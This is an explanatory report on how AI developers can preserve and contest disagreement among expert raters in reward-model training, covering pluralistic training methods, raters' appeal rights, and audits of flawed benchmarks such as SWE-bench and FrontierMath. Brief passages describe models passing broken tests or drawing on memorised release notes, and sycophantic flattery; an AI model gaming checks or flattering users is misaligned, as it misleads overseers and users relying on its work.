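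Asking each person more than one question can help a company tell general indifference from an even split between two firm camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. The company would need to record which judgements came from the same rater.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the individual preferences of 2,387 real raters in the Community Alignment dataset, then calculated how each would fare under different rules. The lottery among raters lost only a limited part of the best possible average welfare, although in theory it can do arbitrarily badly. The same was true in datasets on kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems.

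But outcomes differed widely between raters. Under a pooled reward, some raters did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random, as they did when the researchers maximised average welfare directly. Setting a minimum for every rater could prevent this, but it lowered the average somewhat. Most of that reduction came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. The researchers summarised each answer by 15 features and didn't train a language model, so their results can't show how many users of a real product are in that position.

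## Can a model be trained without erasing disagreement?

To protect people whom a pooled reward serves badly, a developer first has to keep a record of how the raters disagreed. Researchers have proposed several ways to use that record in training, and these methods need very different data.

| Method | Judgements it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Several per item, from anonymous raters | One score per answer, fitted to the split |
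| One output per rater | Many from each identified rater | A prediction of each rater's label |
| Jury learning | Some from each of many identified raters, plus their backgrounds | The predicted verdict of a chosen panel |
| Distributional preference learning | Ordinary preference pairs | A range of scores for each answer |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Several from each identified rater | A model trained for the worst-served group |
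| Calibrated set of reward models | Several per pair, from anonymous raters | Several reward models that split as the raters do |

### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the split among raters, such as 70/30, instead of naming one winner. If $p$ is the share of raters who prefer answer A, the usual loss becomes

$$-p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This is lowest when the reward model predicts exactly $p$, as it would if the developer trained on each rater's choice separately. A soft label therefore keeps every judgement in compact form and avoids the inflated gap that a majority vote produces. But each answer still gets only one score, so the last stage of training can produce a model that almost always writes A, even when raters split 70/30.

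The split is also hard to measure with few raters. If the true split is 70/30, the typical error in $p$ is about 26 percentage points with three raters and about 14 with ten. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proves that this error adds the same amount, on average, to every model's measured loss. So with enough items, a developer can still find the model that fits best.

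A soft label also doesn't show how strongly people feel. Kagrecha and colleagues point out that policies on abortion and traffic could each have 60% support, while a finer scale would show far more polarised opinion on abortion. A developer who wants to know whether doctors are mildly or bitterly divided needs to collect ratings on a finer scale from the start.

### A separate output for each rater

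Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained one language model to predict each rater's labels separately. Their main test used 27,665 social media posts. For each post, about three of a team of 18 raters had judged whether it was hate speech. The model had 18 small output layers, one per rater. Each layer learned only from the posts its rater had labelled, but all 18 shared the part of the model that reads text. For a new post, the model predicts 18 labels, which the developer can count or inspect.

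Training a model on each expert's label, along with who gave it, can help even if the developer only wants the majority's view. Suppose psychiatrists who insist on a disclaimer happen to be the majority on one item's panel and the minority on the next. The majority labels reject the first answer and accept the second, though neither has a disclaimer. A model trained on only the majority labels gets contradictory examples, but one trained on each psychiatrist's labels can learn that some psychiatrists want a disclaimer and others don't.

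Davani and colleagues compared their model, which has 18 outputs, with an ordinary model trained on majority labels. They measured how well each predicted the majority label using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that were flagged. The 18-output model scored 59.5 out of 100, against 57.3 for the ordinary model, and took 22 minutes to train instead of 21. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes, and they scored only 53.5. The posts the 18-output model flagged were more often hateful than those the ordinary model flagged (59% against 50%), but it caught fewer of the hateful posts (60% against 69%), which might make it a worse choice for a safety filter.

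The split among the 18 predictions also tracked the raters' real disagreements better than standard measures of a model's confidence did. Davani and colleagues suggest sending the disputed posts to a human moderator.

The method needs many labels from each person. On a second dataset, labelled for emotions by 82 raters, it beat majority-label training on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept just the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four, though the ranges of results still largely overlapped. The physicians behind HealthBench gave about 330 grades each on average, so a medical dataset may well have too few labels per person for this method.

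*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping raters who tend to agree and training one output per group. On several subjective classification tasks, this did better than both majority voting and modelling each rater, and it needed less computing than a model per rater. But grouping can still erase disagreement within a group, since the only doctor who knows about a new dose limit may be grouped with others who don't.

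### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) also predicts individual raters' labels, but lets the designer choose which of those predictions count. The dataset had 107,620 online comments, each labelled by five of 17,280 raters. Many raters had labelled only about 20 comments, so the researchers used a technique from film recommendation. Their model combines the comment's text with what it has learned about the rater and about people who share the rater's gender, race, politics and other traits.

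On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, jury learning's predictions missed an individual's rating by 0.61 points on average. A standard model that makes one prediction for everyone missed by 0.90, and a version of jury learning given only the rater's demographic groups missed by 0.81. The gap between the two versions of jury learning suggests that people vary a good deal within any demographic group. The standard model was worst for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning cut to 0.65.

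The designer then fills 12 jury seats, for example with six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit those seats, predicts their votes, and reports the typical verdict and who dissented. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. If seven psychiatrists who care mainly about referrals would accept an answer and five who insist on a disclaimer would reject it, replacing two of the seven with psychiatrists who insist on a disclaimer would reverse the verdict. A developer learns more from this than from "58% acceptable", because it shows which choice of experts produced the result.

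When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of raters affects the classifications, but it doesn't show that the new ones were better. The jurors' votes are also predictions of how people would judge comments they have never seen. A company that used predictions of physicians' judgments to approve medical answers would need to have real physicians check a sample.

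### Reward models that predict a spread

In distributional preference learning, introduced by the same 2023 paper that proved the Borda result, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, each answer has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, which measures how widely its scores vary. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

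$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developer can use the spread to avoid divisive answers. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while B has 0.8 and 0.3. A has the higher mean, but a cautious rule that subtracts one standard deviation gives A −1 and B 0.5, so B wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's early preference data. Raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the less harmful one in the other. The reward model was trained without labels showing which instruction applied to each pair, but it assigned more uncertainty where the two goals conflicted. A cautious rule like the one above then made it much less likely to give the higher score to an answer in which a chatbot had complied with a jailbreak, a prompt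 designed to get around its safety training. The conflict came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would detect a dispute between cardiologists.

Comparisons alone also may not reveal whether two answers are close in quality or far apart and disputed. If 70% of raters prefer A, for example, the formula fits equally well with a score gap of 0.52 and a combined spread of 1, or with a gap of 1.05 and a combined spread of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse quality labels for individual answers to pin down the scores. It also notes that an earlier study found such models about as good as the standard Bradley-Terry kind, so the added complexity doesn't necessarily improve predictions.

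### Training for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that raters belong to a few hidden groups. Its algorithm fits a reward model to each provisional group, moves each rater to the group whose reward model best explains their choices, and repeats both steps. It then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards.

Suppose 70 doctors and 30 doctors have different views about the ibuprofen question and score three possible replies out of ten.

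| Reply | The 70 doctors | The 30 doctors | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the risks | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 2 |
| Refers to a pharmacist | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Explains briefly, then refers | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Maximising the average score favours the first reply, while maximising the lowest score favours the third. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences. The minimum shortfall they derive grows as the group's share of the data shrinks. They demonstrated the problem with film reviews written by GPT-2, a small early language model. Most raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones, but training on a single reward made the reviews positive without regard to length. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their own method served both groups better, including with a larger model, Tulu2-7B.

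The method is harder to apply to experts. Chhan and colleagues note that the developer has to specify the number of groups in advance. The developer also has to put the groups' scores on a common scale, because preference pairs show only the differences between answers' scores within a group. If one group's scores were all ten points higher, that group would never count as the worst served. And if the smaller group consists of doctors who remember an outdated dose limit, protecting that group means moving the answer towards the outdated limit.

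### A set of reward models that splits as raters do

Halpern and colleagues train several reward models and combine their rankings by weighted vote. The set is calibrated if, for any two answers A and B, the weighted share of models that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. Two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 could reproduce the doctors' split on the ibuprofen question. Matching thousands of splits is much harder, because each model has to rank all its answers consistently. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but the researchers prove that a good approximation needs only a few reward models, however many raters there are.

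They fit the first reward model to soft labels, train each later model on the remaining errors, and adjust the weights each time. They tested sets of up to eight models on four public datasets, three with human raters and one with scores from AI models. Sets of only two to four models predicted the splits in preference on new prompts better than any single reward model that always votes one way. Improvement tapered off at around six models.

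That comparison is a fairly weak test. A voter that always sides with the majority has a squared error of 0.09 on a 70/30 pair, whereas an ordinary reward model that predicts a 70% chance has no error. The advantage of the set is that training a separate language model on each reward would give the minority's answer a model of its own, instead of letting optimisation remove it. Halpern and colleagues didn't train those language models, but they had the reward models rank 100 possible answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed.

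The reward models in a set may not correspond to any real groups of experts. If 70% of doctors prefer detail in answers about ibuprofen and 70% prefer it in answers about sleeping pills, anywhere from 40% to 70% might prefer it in both. Anonymous data that gives only the split on each question can't narrow that range, so one of the reward models could represent a combination of preferences that no doctor has. A company that labelled that model "the cautious clinician" would be guessing that such doctors exist.

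### Imitating nine experts

All of these methods assume that a model can learn an expert's standard from examples. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this assumption with nine experts, three of them researchers in language technology and six from the IT industry. The experts scored business proposals based on patents for technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, market size, competitive advantage and whether anyone needed the product. They then filled in a questionnaire about their background, criteria and reasons for particular scores.

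The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, match each expert's scores. They gave it no examples, put a few examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on that expert's scores. They also tried model editing, which changes a small part of a model's internal knowledge, usually to update facts. The edits used a few of the expert's examples, first with only the expert's background and then with the stated criteria as well. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the same score as the expert.

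| Expert | No examples | A few examples | Fine-tuning | Editing with background | Change when criteria added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 42% | 34% | 34% | +2 |
| B | 23% | 44% | 44% | 32% | −3 |
| C | 2% | 11% | 29% | 23% | −2 |
| D | 9% | 30% | 46% | 20% | 0 |
| E | 18% | 23% | 22% | 23% | −4 |
| F | 15% | 23% | 28% | 28% | −1 |
| G | 15% | 19% | 31% | 32% | −13 |
| H | 14% | 30% | 33% | 34% | −3 |
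| I | 14% | 22% | 34% | 39% | −4 |

No method worked best for everyone. Fine-tuning was more than twice as accurate as editing for expert D, while editing did slightly better for five others. The average gain also depended on the example used, ranging from 2.5 to 8 percentage points across ten examples that the researchers tried one at a time. Accuracy stopped improving reliably after about six edits.

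Some of the differences between experts may have little to do with the subtlety of their judgement. A program that always answered "2" would match nearly all of psychiatrist C's boundary ratings. Lin and colleagues don't report how well a constant guess would do for each of their experts, so an expert who looks easy to imitate may just give the same rating most of the time.

Accuracy also varied by criterion, averaging 36% for technical validity but 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues explain that judging innovation takes knowledge and values that the proposal doesn't contain. But random guessing on a ten-point scale would be right 10% of the time, so 4% suggests that the model consistently scored too high or too low. Part of that error might be easy to correct.

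Surprisingly, adding an expert's own criteria to their background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. When the expert's reasons were added as well, accuracy was still lower than with background alone for seven. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't fully put into words. They also acknowledge that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so some of the criteria may not reflect how they actually decided.

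If that is right, a rubric could accurately record what an expert says but poorly predict what the expert would choose. A company could check this by asking the expert to rank new answers without the rubric, then comparing that ranking with the rubric's. But Lin and colleagues inserted general descriptions into a model's parameters to make it imitate one person, so their study didn't test rubrics, which usually set a common standard for a specific question.

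Most of the drops are also small. Expert C's percentages would fit a fall from 10 matches to 9 out of 43. Only G's drop looks large, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They used one model and one editing method, so longer text might have made the edits work less well, regardless of its content. Inserting another expert's criteria of the same length would have tested that.

About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. They gave the same score 37.5% of the time, a score one point higher 37.5% of the time, and a score one point lower 25% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many scores this covers, and based on the percentages, there could have been as few as eight. Still, if experts match their own earlier scores that rarely, a model that matches them 46% of the time may be about as good as anyone could expect.

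### The model must still give one answer

Even if a developer could predict how every clinician would judge a reply, a user who asks a question would still get one reply. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a system containing many preferences needs an explicit rule for combining them. *Hidden Consensus* makes the related objection that training designed to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

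Sometimes one reply can satisfy both sides. Psychiatrists A and C might both like a reply that recommends professional help and says it comes from an AI. A developer could search for such replies using separate predictions for A and C, but might not know what was missing with only their average. This may be the best practical reason to keep disagreement in the data, even for a model that always gives a single recommendation.

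When no reply satisfies everyone, the right response depends on why the clinicians disagree. If they disagree because the user left out a detail, the model should ask for it and mention any danger in the same reply. For example, if a parent reports a child's fever without giving an age, the model can say that a newborn with a fever needs urgent care and ask how old the child is. Asking is unsafe when it delays advice that applies whatever the answer, and merely annoying when the answer wouldn't change the reply.

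If clinicians have the facts and still favour different treatments, the model can present more than one view. This is often called Overton pluralism, after the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. Wu and Bodhwani describe two measures for it. Coverage is the share of supported views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of included views that people actually support. If clinicians defend three treatments, and an answer lists two of them plus two that nobody defends, its coverage is 67% and its validity 50%. Adding more options can raise coverage while making the advice worse. The approach suits a choice between two safe treatments with different side effects. It would be dangerous to present an outdated dose limit as one side of a debate, or to list options for someone who needs an ambulance.

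Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies that tested this kind of answer against a clearly defined group of people, and none of the four looked at a particular profession or other subgroup. They found many more studies on imitating a given perspective or reproducing a range of opinions.

Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as people in the reference group would. Halpern and colleagues suggest doing this by picking one of their models at random for each request, according to its weight. That could make a story-writing tool less repetitive, and it would be useful for predicting how a panel of physicians will vote, but it is the worst choice for advising patients. Suppose 5% of clinicians would tell the user who has barely slept for four days and feels wonderful to keep a regular bedtime, and the rest would advise seeing a doctor. A model that matched this split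 would tell about 50 of every 1,000 such users to keep a regular bedtime rather than see a doctor.

A model can also match the overall split of opinion while getting each group's views badly wrong. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group prefers an option by 80 to 20 and an equally large group rejects it by 80 to 20. A model that swaps the two groups' views still reproduces the overall 50/50 split exactly. If the groups were clinicians who treat teenagers and clinicians who treat adults, each set of patients would mostly get the advice meant for the other.

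A model can adapt to the user in two ways. It can follow a perspective that the user names, which researchers call steerable pluralism, or it can learn an individual's preferences, which is personalisation. Both suit decisions that belong to the patient, such as how much detail to give or whether avoiding drowsiness matters more than faster relief, but neither should change the maximum dose. Adapting is riskiest when the illness itself affects what the user wants to hear, as it might for someone at the start of a manic episode.

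*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a reward model directly causes sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, when it prefers a revised answer just because that answer agrees with the user. It recommends testing models with a second message in which the user pushes back, and rewarding them for changing their answer only when the user supplies new evidence or a new argument. For example, a medical chatbot should change its recommendation if the user says "I'm allergic to that", but not if the user just says "I don't like that answer".

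Halpern and colleagues add that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested subjects, but that relying on refusals makes a model less useful. In medicine, a refusal can also do harm if the user concludes that the question wasn't urgent.

### Use in commercial models

The experiments above used research datasets. Some of the researchers worked at Google, Apple or Amazon, but none of the experiments shows that a company trains a commercial chatbot with one of these methods. Halpern and colleagues say that several high-profile deployments trained only on binary labels and discarded the splits. Companies disclose too little about their preference data for outsiders to tell whether that has changed.

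## How can a preferred answer be challenged or revised?

A company that keeps each expert's judgement can also check later whether a label was right, once someone has questioned it. What happens next depends on who questions the label and what they object to.

| What is in dispute | Who can start the challenge | Who decides | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label or grade | A rater or reviewer on the project | A senior reviewer or the company's researchers | The label, or the rubric behind it |
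| A rater's removal or unpaid work | The rater | The platform, and possibly a court | The rater's account or pay |
| A reference answer in a test | Anyone who can see it | Whoever maintains the test | The answer key and the models' scores |
| A rule in a behaviour document | Staff, or outsiders through feedback and consultations | The company | The wording, and perhaps later labels |

### Disputes inside a project

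OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes one of the clearer public procedures, which was used to check a coding test called SWE-bench Pro. Five experienced software engineers reviewed each doubtful task. They formed their own view from the task, its tests and its reference answer before looking at an AI system's analysis, which should have made them less likely to just accept its conclusion. They then chose a label and a severity rating, and escalated cases where they disagreed or felt unsure. OpenAI doesn't explain who settled those cases or how often the final decision went against the majority. GDPval's repeated reviews also let reviewers send work back, but these reviews covered the tasks, not the grades.

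Under EnterpriseVal, a business test, the rubric is revised when agreement between raters (kappa) falls below 0.6, and the company may not use the disputed measure to decide whether to deploy a system. Ali and colleagues present this procedure as a proposal, separate from the results they report from a pilot at a bank.

A rule like this gives graders some collective power, because enough disagreement forces a rewrite. If two graders each accept half of the answers, they must disagree on more than 20 in 100 to bring kappa below 0.6. If each accepts 80%, 13 disagreements are enough. But the rule counts all disagreements equally, however serious they are. A doctor who rejects five answers out of 100 for giving an outdated dose limit won't trigger a revision, even if those five are the only dangerous ones.

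Ali and colleagues also suggest planting known defects to see how many the reviewers catch. If a company plants 50 unsafe doses and reviewers notice 35, their catch rate is 70%. This would show whether an extra tier of review finds anything. It can't expose a mistake that the company believes is correct, because nobody would think to plant it.

Raters on commercial projects may find it hard to raise a dispute. A communications expert who worked for a leading AI lab through a talent broker told Bianet that team leaders rarely answered questions about broken tasks or changing guidelines, and some had written "No DMs!" on their profiles. Her colleagues worried that they could lose the job over a single badly rated task. This is one person's account of one project, but a rater in that position has good reason to give the expected label. If raters do that, the company's agreement figures would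 overstate how much they actually agree.

### Removal and withheld pay

One rater had a different complaint, about losing the job. Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, reports that the worker's account was closed after accusations of cheating, with $3,000 of work unpaid. The worker denies cheating. Dagens PS took the story from the magazine Fast Company, which took it from a Trustpilot review, so the account is third-hand and gives only the worker's side. Dagens PS doesn't say whether the platform offered an appeal.

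Some disputes over pay and employment status have reached the courts. According to Bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, misclassified employees as contractors and not paid them for time spent waiting for tasks. Surge AI faces class-action claims of wage theft and misclassification, which remain allegations. Cases like these can recover money for a large group of workers, but they don't determine whether any of the workers' judgements were right.

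### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is the law that comes closest to giving raters a right of appeal. Its definition of a platform includes businesses that organise paid online work for clients and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The preamble mentions microwork platforms and gives "tagging" as an example of their tasks.

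Firms that recruit expert raters probably fit this definition, especially if they use monitoring software. The definition doesn't depend on the size or difficulty of a task, so it can apply even though their tasks may take hours and require a medical degree. But the directive covers only work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so it could protect a cardiologist in Lyon but not one in Florida or Manila. It would probably have excluded many of the contractors who trained InstructGPT.

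Suppose the cardiologist who disagreed with 20 of the company's 100 gold labels works from Lyon, and a platform closes her account because software puts her agreement at 80% and the company requires 85%. Once France has put the directive into law:

- A human being, not software, must take the decision to close the account.
- The platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.
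- She can ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, substantiated reply within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her.

She could also ask which factors the automated system uses and how much each counts, and learn from the answer that the platform was measuring her agreement with the gold labels.

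But the platform could accurately reply that she scored 80% and the pass mark is 85%. The directive regulates decisions about workers, and none of its articles requires anyone to check whether the gold labels were medically correct. It bans retaliation against workers who use their rights under it, but disputing a gold label isn't one of those rights. The labels would most likely be disclosed in a lawsuit, because the directive lets courts order a platform to produce relevant evidence, including confidential material.

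The right to reasons and review also covers only decisions that an automated system made or supported. An agreement score calculated by software would probably count as support. The rule might not cover a team leader who removes a rater after an argument on Slack without consulting a score.

Few raters can use these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft, and that France's labour minister had admitted the country would be late.

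If a government is late putting this directive into national law, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays over a different one, on whistle-blowers. But a directive binds governments, so a rater in Germany or France probably can't rely on this directive against a private platform until national law changes. Human Rights Watch says employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

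The International Labour Organization's Convention No. 193 could eventually protect raters elsewhere. It was adopted on 12 June 2026 and covers platform workers whether or not they are legally employees, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* explains that workers must be able to request a review with human involvement when an automated system refuses them pay or removes them. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and like the directive, it covers how workers are treated, not the label.

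### Audits of reference answers

Outsiders can challenge an answer key more easily than a private label if they can see the key. In 2026, three well-known tests turned out to have many faulty items, although experts had written or checked them. All three test finished models, so they show how often expert-made keys are faulty, but not how often training data is.

| Test | What the checkers examined | Items they found faulty |
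|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, picked because a model often failed them | At least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks by automated filter, then 286 in more depth | 27.4% of the 731 by one method, 34.1% by another |
| FrontierMath | Problems across all four tiers | 42% of all problems |

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified describes a fault in a real program. A model writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, so the tests serve as the answer key. OpenAI built this collection in 2024. Three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500.

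OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem's description, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

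The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because they already looked suspicious. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and nobody reports having checked the other 362 in the same way. Even 16% is a lot for problems that had each passed review by three experts. The reviewers may have struggled to imagine every correct solution that a test would reject. Repeated attempts by a capable model, 64 per problem in this audit, can reveal some of those solutions.

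Looking only at failures, though, finds keys that reject good answers but will usually miss keys that accept bad ones. A high pass rate is poor evidence that a key is sound, because the key may accept bad answers or the model may have seen the answer the key expects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, and in one case the model's reasoning drew on the program's release notes.

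OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that Scale AI had released the test, so this was closer to an outside audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then examined those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. The engineers, working separately, judged 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken.

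The two reviews differed most over tests that were too lenient. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Such faults matter more if developers use similar tests as a training reward, because training then rewards incomplete work.

The best models had scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Either the tests accepted incomplete work, or the models guessed or had memorized requirements that the task descriptions left out.

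Who makes a complaint seems to affect how far it gets. A contributor to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum discussion, reports auditing the whole benchmark and finding 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable. The contributor told the maintainers and got no reply. OpenAI couldn't rewrite Scale AI's test either, but it could publicly tell other developers to treat the results with caution. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since tests that reject correct code make its models look worse.

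### FrontierMath and the limits of outside checking

Errors can survive expert review even in mathematics, which ought to be the easiest subject for an answer key because most problems have one right answer. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems in FrontierMath, and the organisation that runs it then gave a random sample a second review. Epoch AI's *The Benchmark* reported that about 1 in 20 of the sampled problems had errors that needed correcting.

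On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a later AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch released a corrected version a month later, after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of what must have been 350.

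The jump from 5% to 42% is too large to be chance in a reasonably sized random sample. Epoch may have counted smaller errors the second time, but that can't explain the apparently fatal errors in a third of the problems. Perhaps the earlier reviewers followed each author's solution and accepted its mistakes, while a system that solved the problems independently got different answers. Whatever the cause, a second expert's approval was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

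Epoch was checking its own work, and outsiders could have done little of this checking. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the test, and Epoch can't share them without OpenAI's written permission, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains. Epoch has made only 12 problems public. There is good reason to keep problems private, because models may learn published answers, which makes their scores less meaningful. But secrecy also prevents outside mathematicians from seeing the private problems and finding errors in them.

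Errors in a problem can be corrected quickly when readers can see it. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong discussion, one problem's author thanks a reader for noticing a nonsensical formula in it. Epoch corrected the formula on its website. The author still thought the reader had gone too far in calling the whole problem nonsense, since models seemed to work out what it meant.

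These error rates can't be applied directly to training data, because the tests were unusually difficult and training labels could be more or less reliable. An auditor would also need a different method to check a preference pair. If answer A recommends an unsafe dose, the auditor can use a pharmacology reference to show that the rater was wrong to prefer it. But if A is detailed, B is brief and both are safe, the auditor can only check whether the rater followed the guidelines or ask more experts which answer they prefer.

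### When the company changes the rule

A company can also reverse a preference by changing its behaviour document. OpenAI's 2025 public survey, for example, led its internal reviewers to approve wording that makes clear the model may write political content for a broad audience. Participants whose proposals OpenAI rejected had no way to appeal.

Revising the written rules doesn't change the labels that raters have already produced. Suppose a company has 1,000 pairs in which raters preferred a refusal to a political speech written for a general audience. It then publicly changes its rule to allow such speeches and collects 500 new pairs in which raters prefer the speech. Raters preferred the refusal in two-thirds of the combined 1,500 pairs, so if the company trains a reward model on all of them, the best-fitting score for the refusal is still about 0.69 higher than the score for the speech.

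The company could delete the old pairs, relabel them, or collect more than 1,000 new ones. Relabelling is fairly easy if an AI grader made the judgements, because the company can give it the new rule and run it again. Using human experts costs more, but perhaps not very much. Even at GDPval's $86 per expert review, checking 1,000 pairs would cost $86,000.

Finding the affected pairs may be harder than paying to relabel them. A company can't tell from the label "chosen" alone whether the rater preferred a refusal because of the political rule or because the speech was badly written. Ali and colleagues recommend storing the rubric with the versions of the AI grader, its prompt and the examples used to check it. A company could similarly record, for each training label, which guidelines the rater used and, ideally, a short reason for the choice.

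No public account of OpenAI's 2025 change seems to explain whether the company relabelled older pairs. It may not have needed to relabel many, since the change was a clarification that some raters may already have been following. The same question applies to the larger revision of October 2026, and the company's models did not yet fully reflect that revision when it was published.

### Can anyone contest one training judgement?

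A user who receives bad advice about ibuprofen has no practical way to find the judgement behind it. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once, so labels about different drugs may have influenced the answer, and even the company might not be able to trace which ones did. The user can press thumbs-down, but this adds a new judgement, which the company might not use, and doesn't change the old ones. If enough people complain, the company may withdraw a whole model, as OpenAI did with a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, but users still won't learn from this whether a particular label was wrong.

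Experts have slightly more influence while working on a project, because some projects let them escalate disputes. After they leave, they may be able to challenge their removal or recover their pay. Experts who never worked on the project can criticise the behaviour document or a public test, but will rarely see a preference pair from a commercial model's training data.

No leading developer appears to publish a procedure that lets an affected user or a dissenting expert reopen a particular training judgement and receive a reasoned decision. Developers may still have private procedures. A company may well have a medical panel that reviews disputed labels every week, for example, but confidentiality agreements would stop its members from discussing it. To settle the question, companies would need to disclose how many labels raters disputed, who decided those disputes and how many labels changed.

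Letting people contest the criteria would probably be more useful than letting them contest individual labels, since one bad criterion can affect thousands of answers. Hisada and colleagues could read a HealthBench rubric, so they were able to point out that it both rewarded and penalised the same advice about stopping a medication. Outsiders can't check the unpublished rubrics that companies use in training.

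## How do these choices change what models say?

Researchers can train small models that differ in a single choice and compare their answers, even without access to companies' training data. These experiments give the clearest evidence, because two companies' products differ in hundreds of ways besides the choice of raters.

### Training on different people's ratings

Besides comparing aggregation rules, Ali and colleagues varied whose ratings a model learned from. They trained one set of models on women's ratings and another on men's, then did the same for liberals and conservatives and for White and Black participants. In each comparison, the two groups supplied equal numbers of ratings for answers from the same pool. The researchers repeated every comparison on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

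The groups had rated the answers differently to begin with. The paper reports that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, but this is a difference in odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, an otherwise similar man would have about a 45% chance. If a liberal had a 50% chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, a similar conservative would have a 56% chance. If a White participant had a 50% chance of doing so, a similar Black participant would have a 59% chance.

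The choice of raters also changed the trained models' answers. An AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, classified answers as emotionally aware about 5 percentage points more often when the model was trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives'. The gap was about the same between models trained on White participants' ratings and those trained on Black participants', with the former rated higher. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. Each effect appeared only in the quality that the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

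Generous scoring alone can't explain these results. Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which depends only on which of two answers scored higher, so a group that gave every answer an extra point would produce the same pairs.

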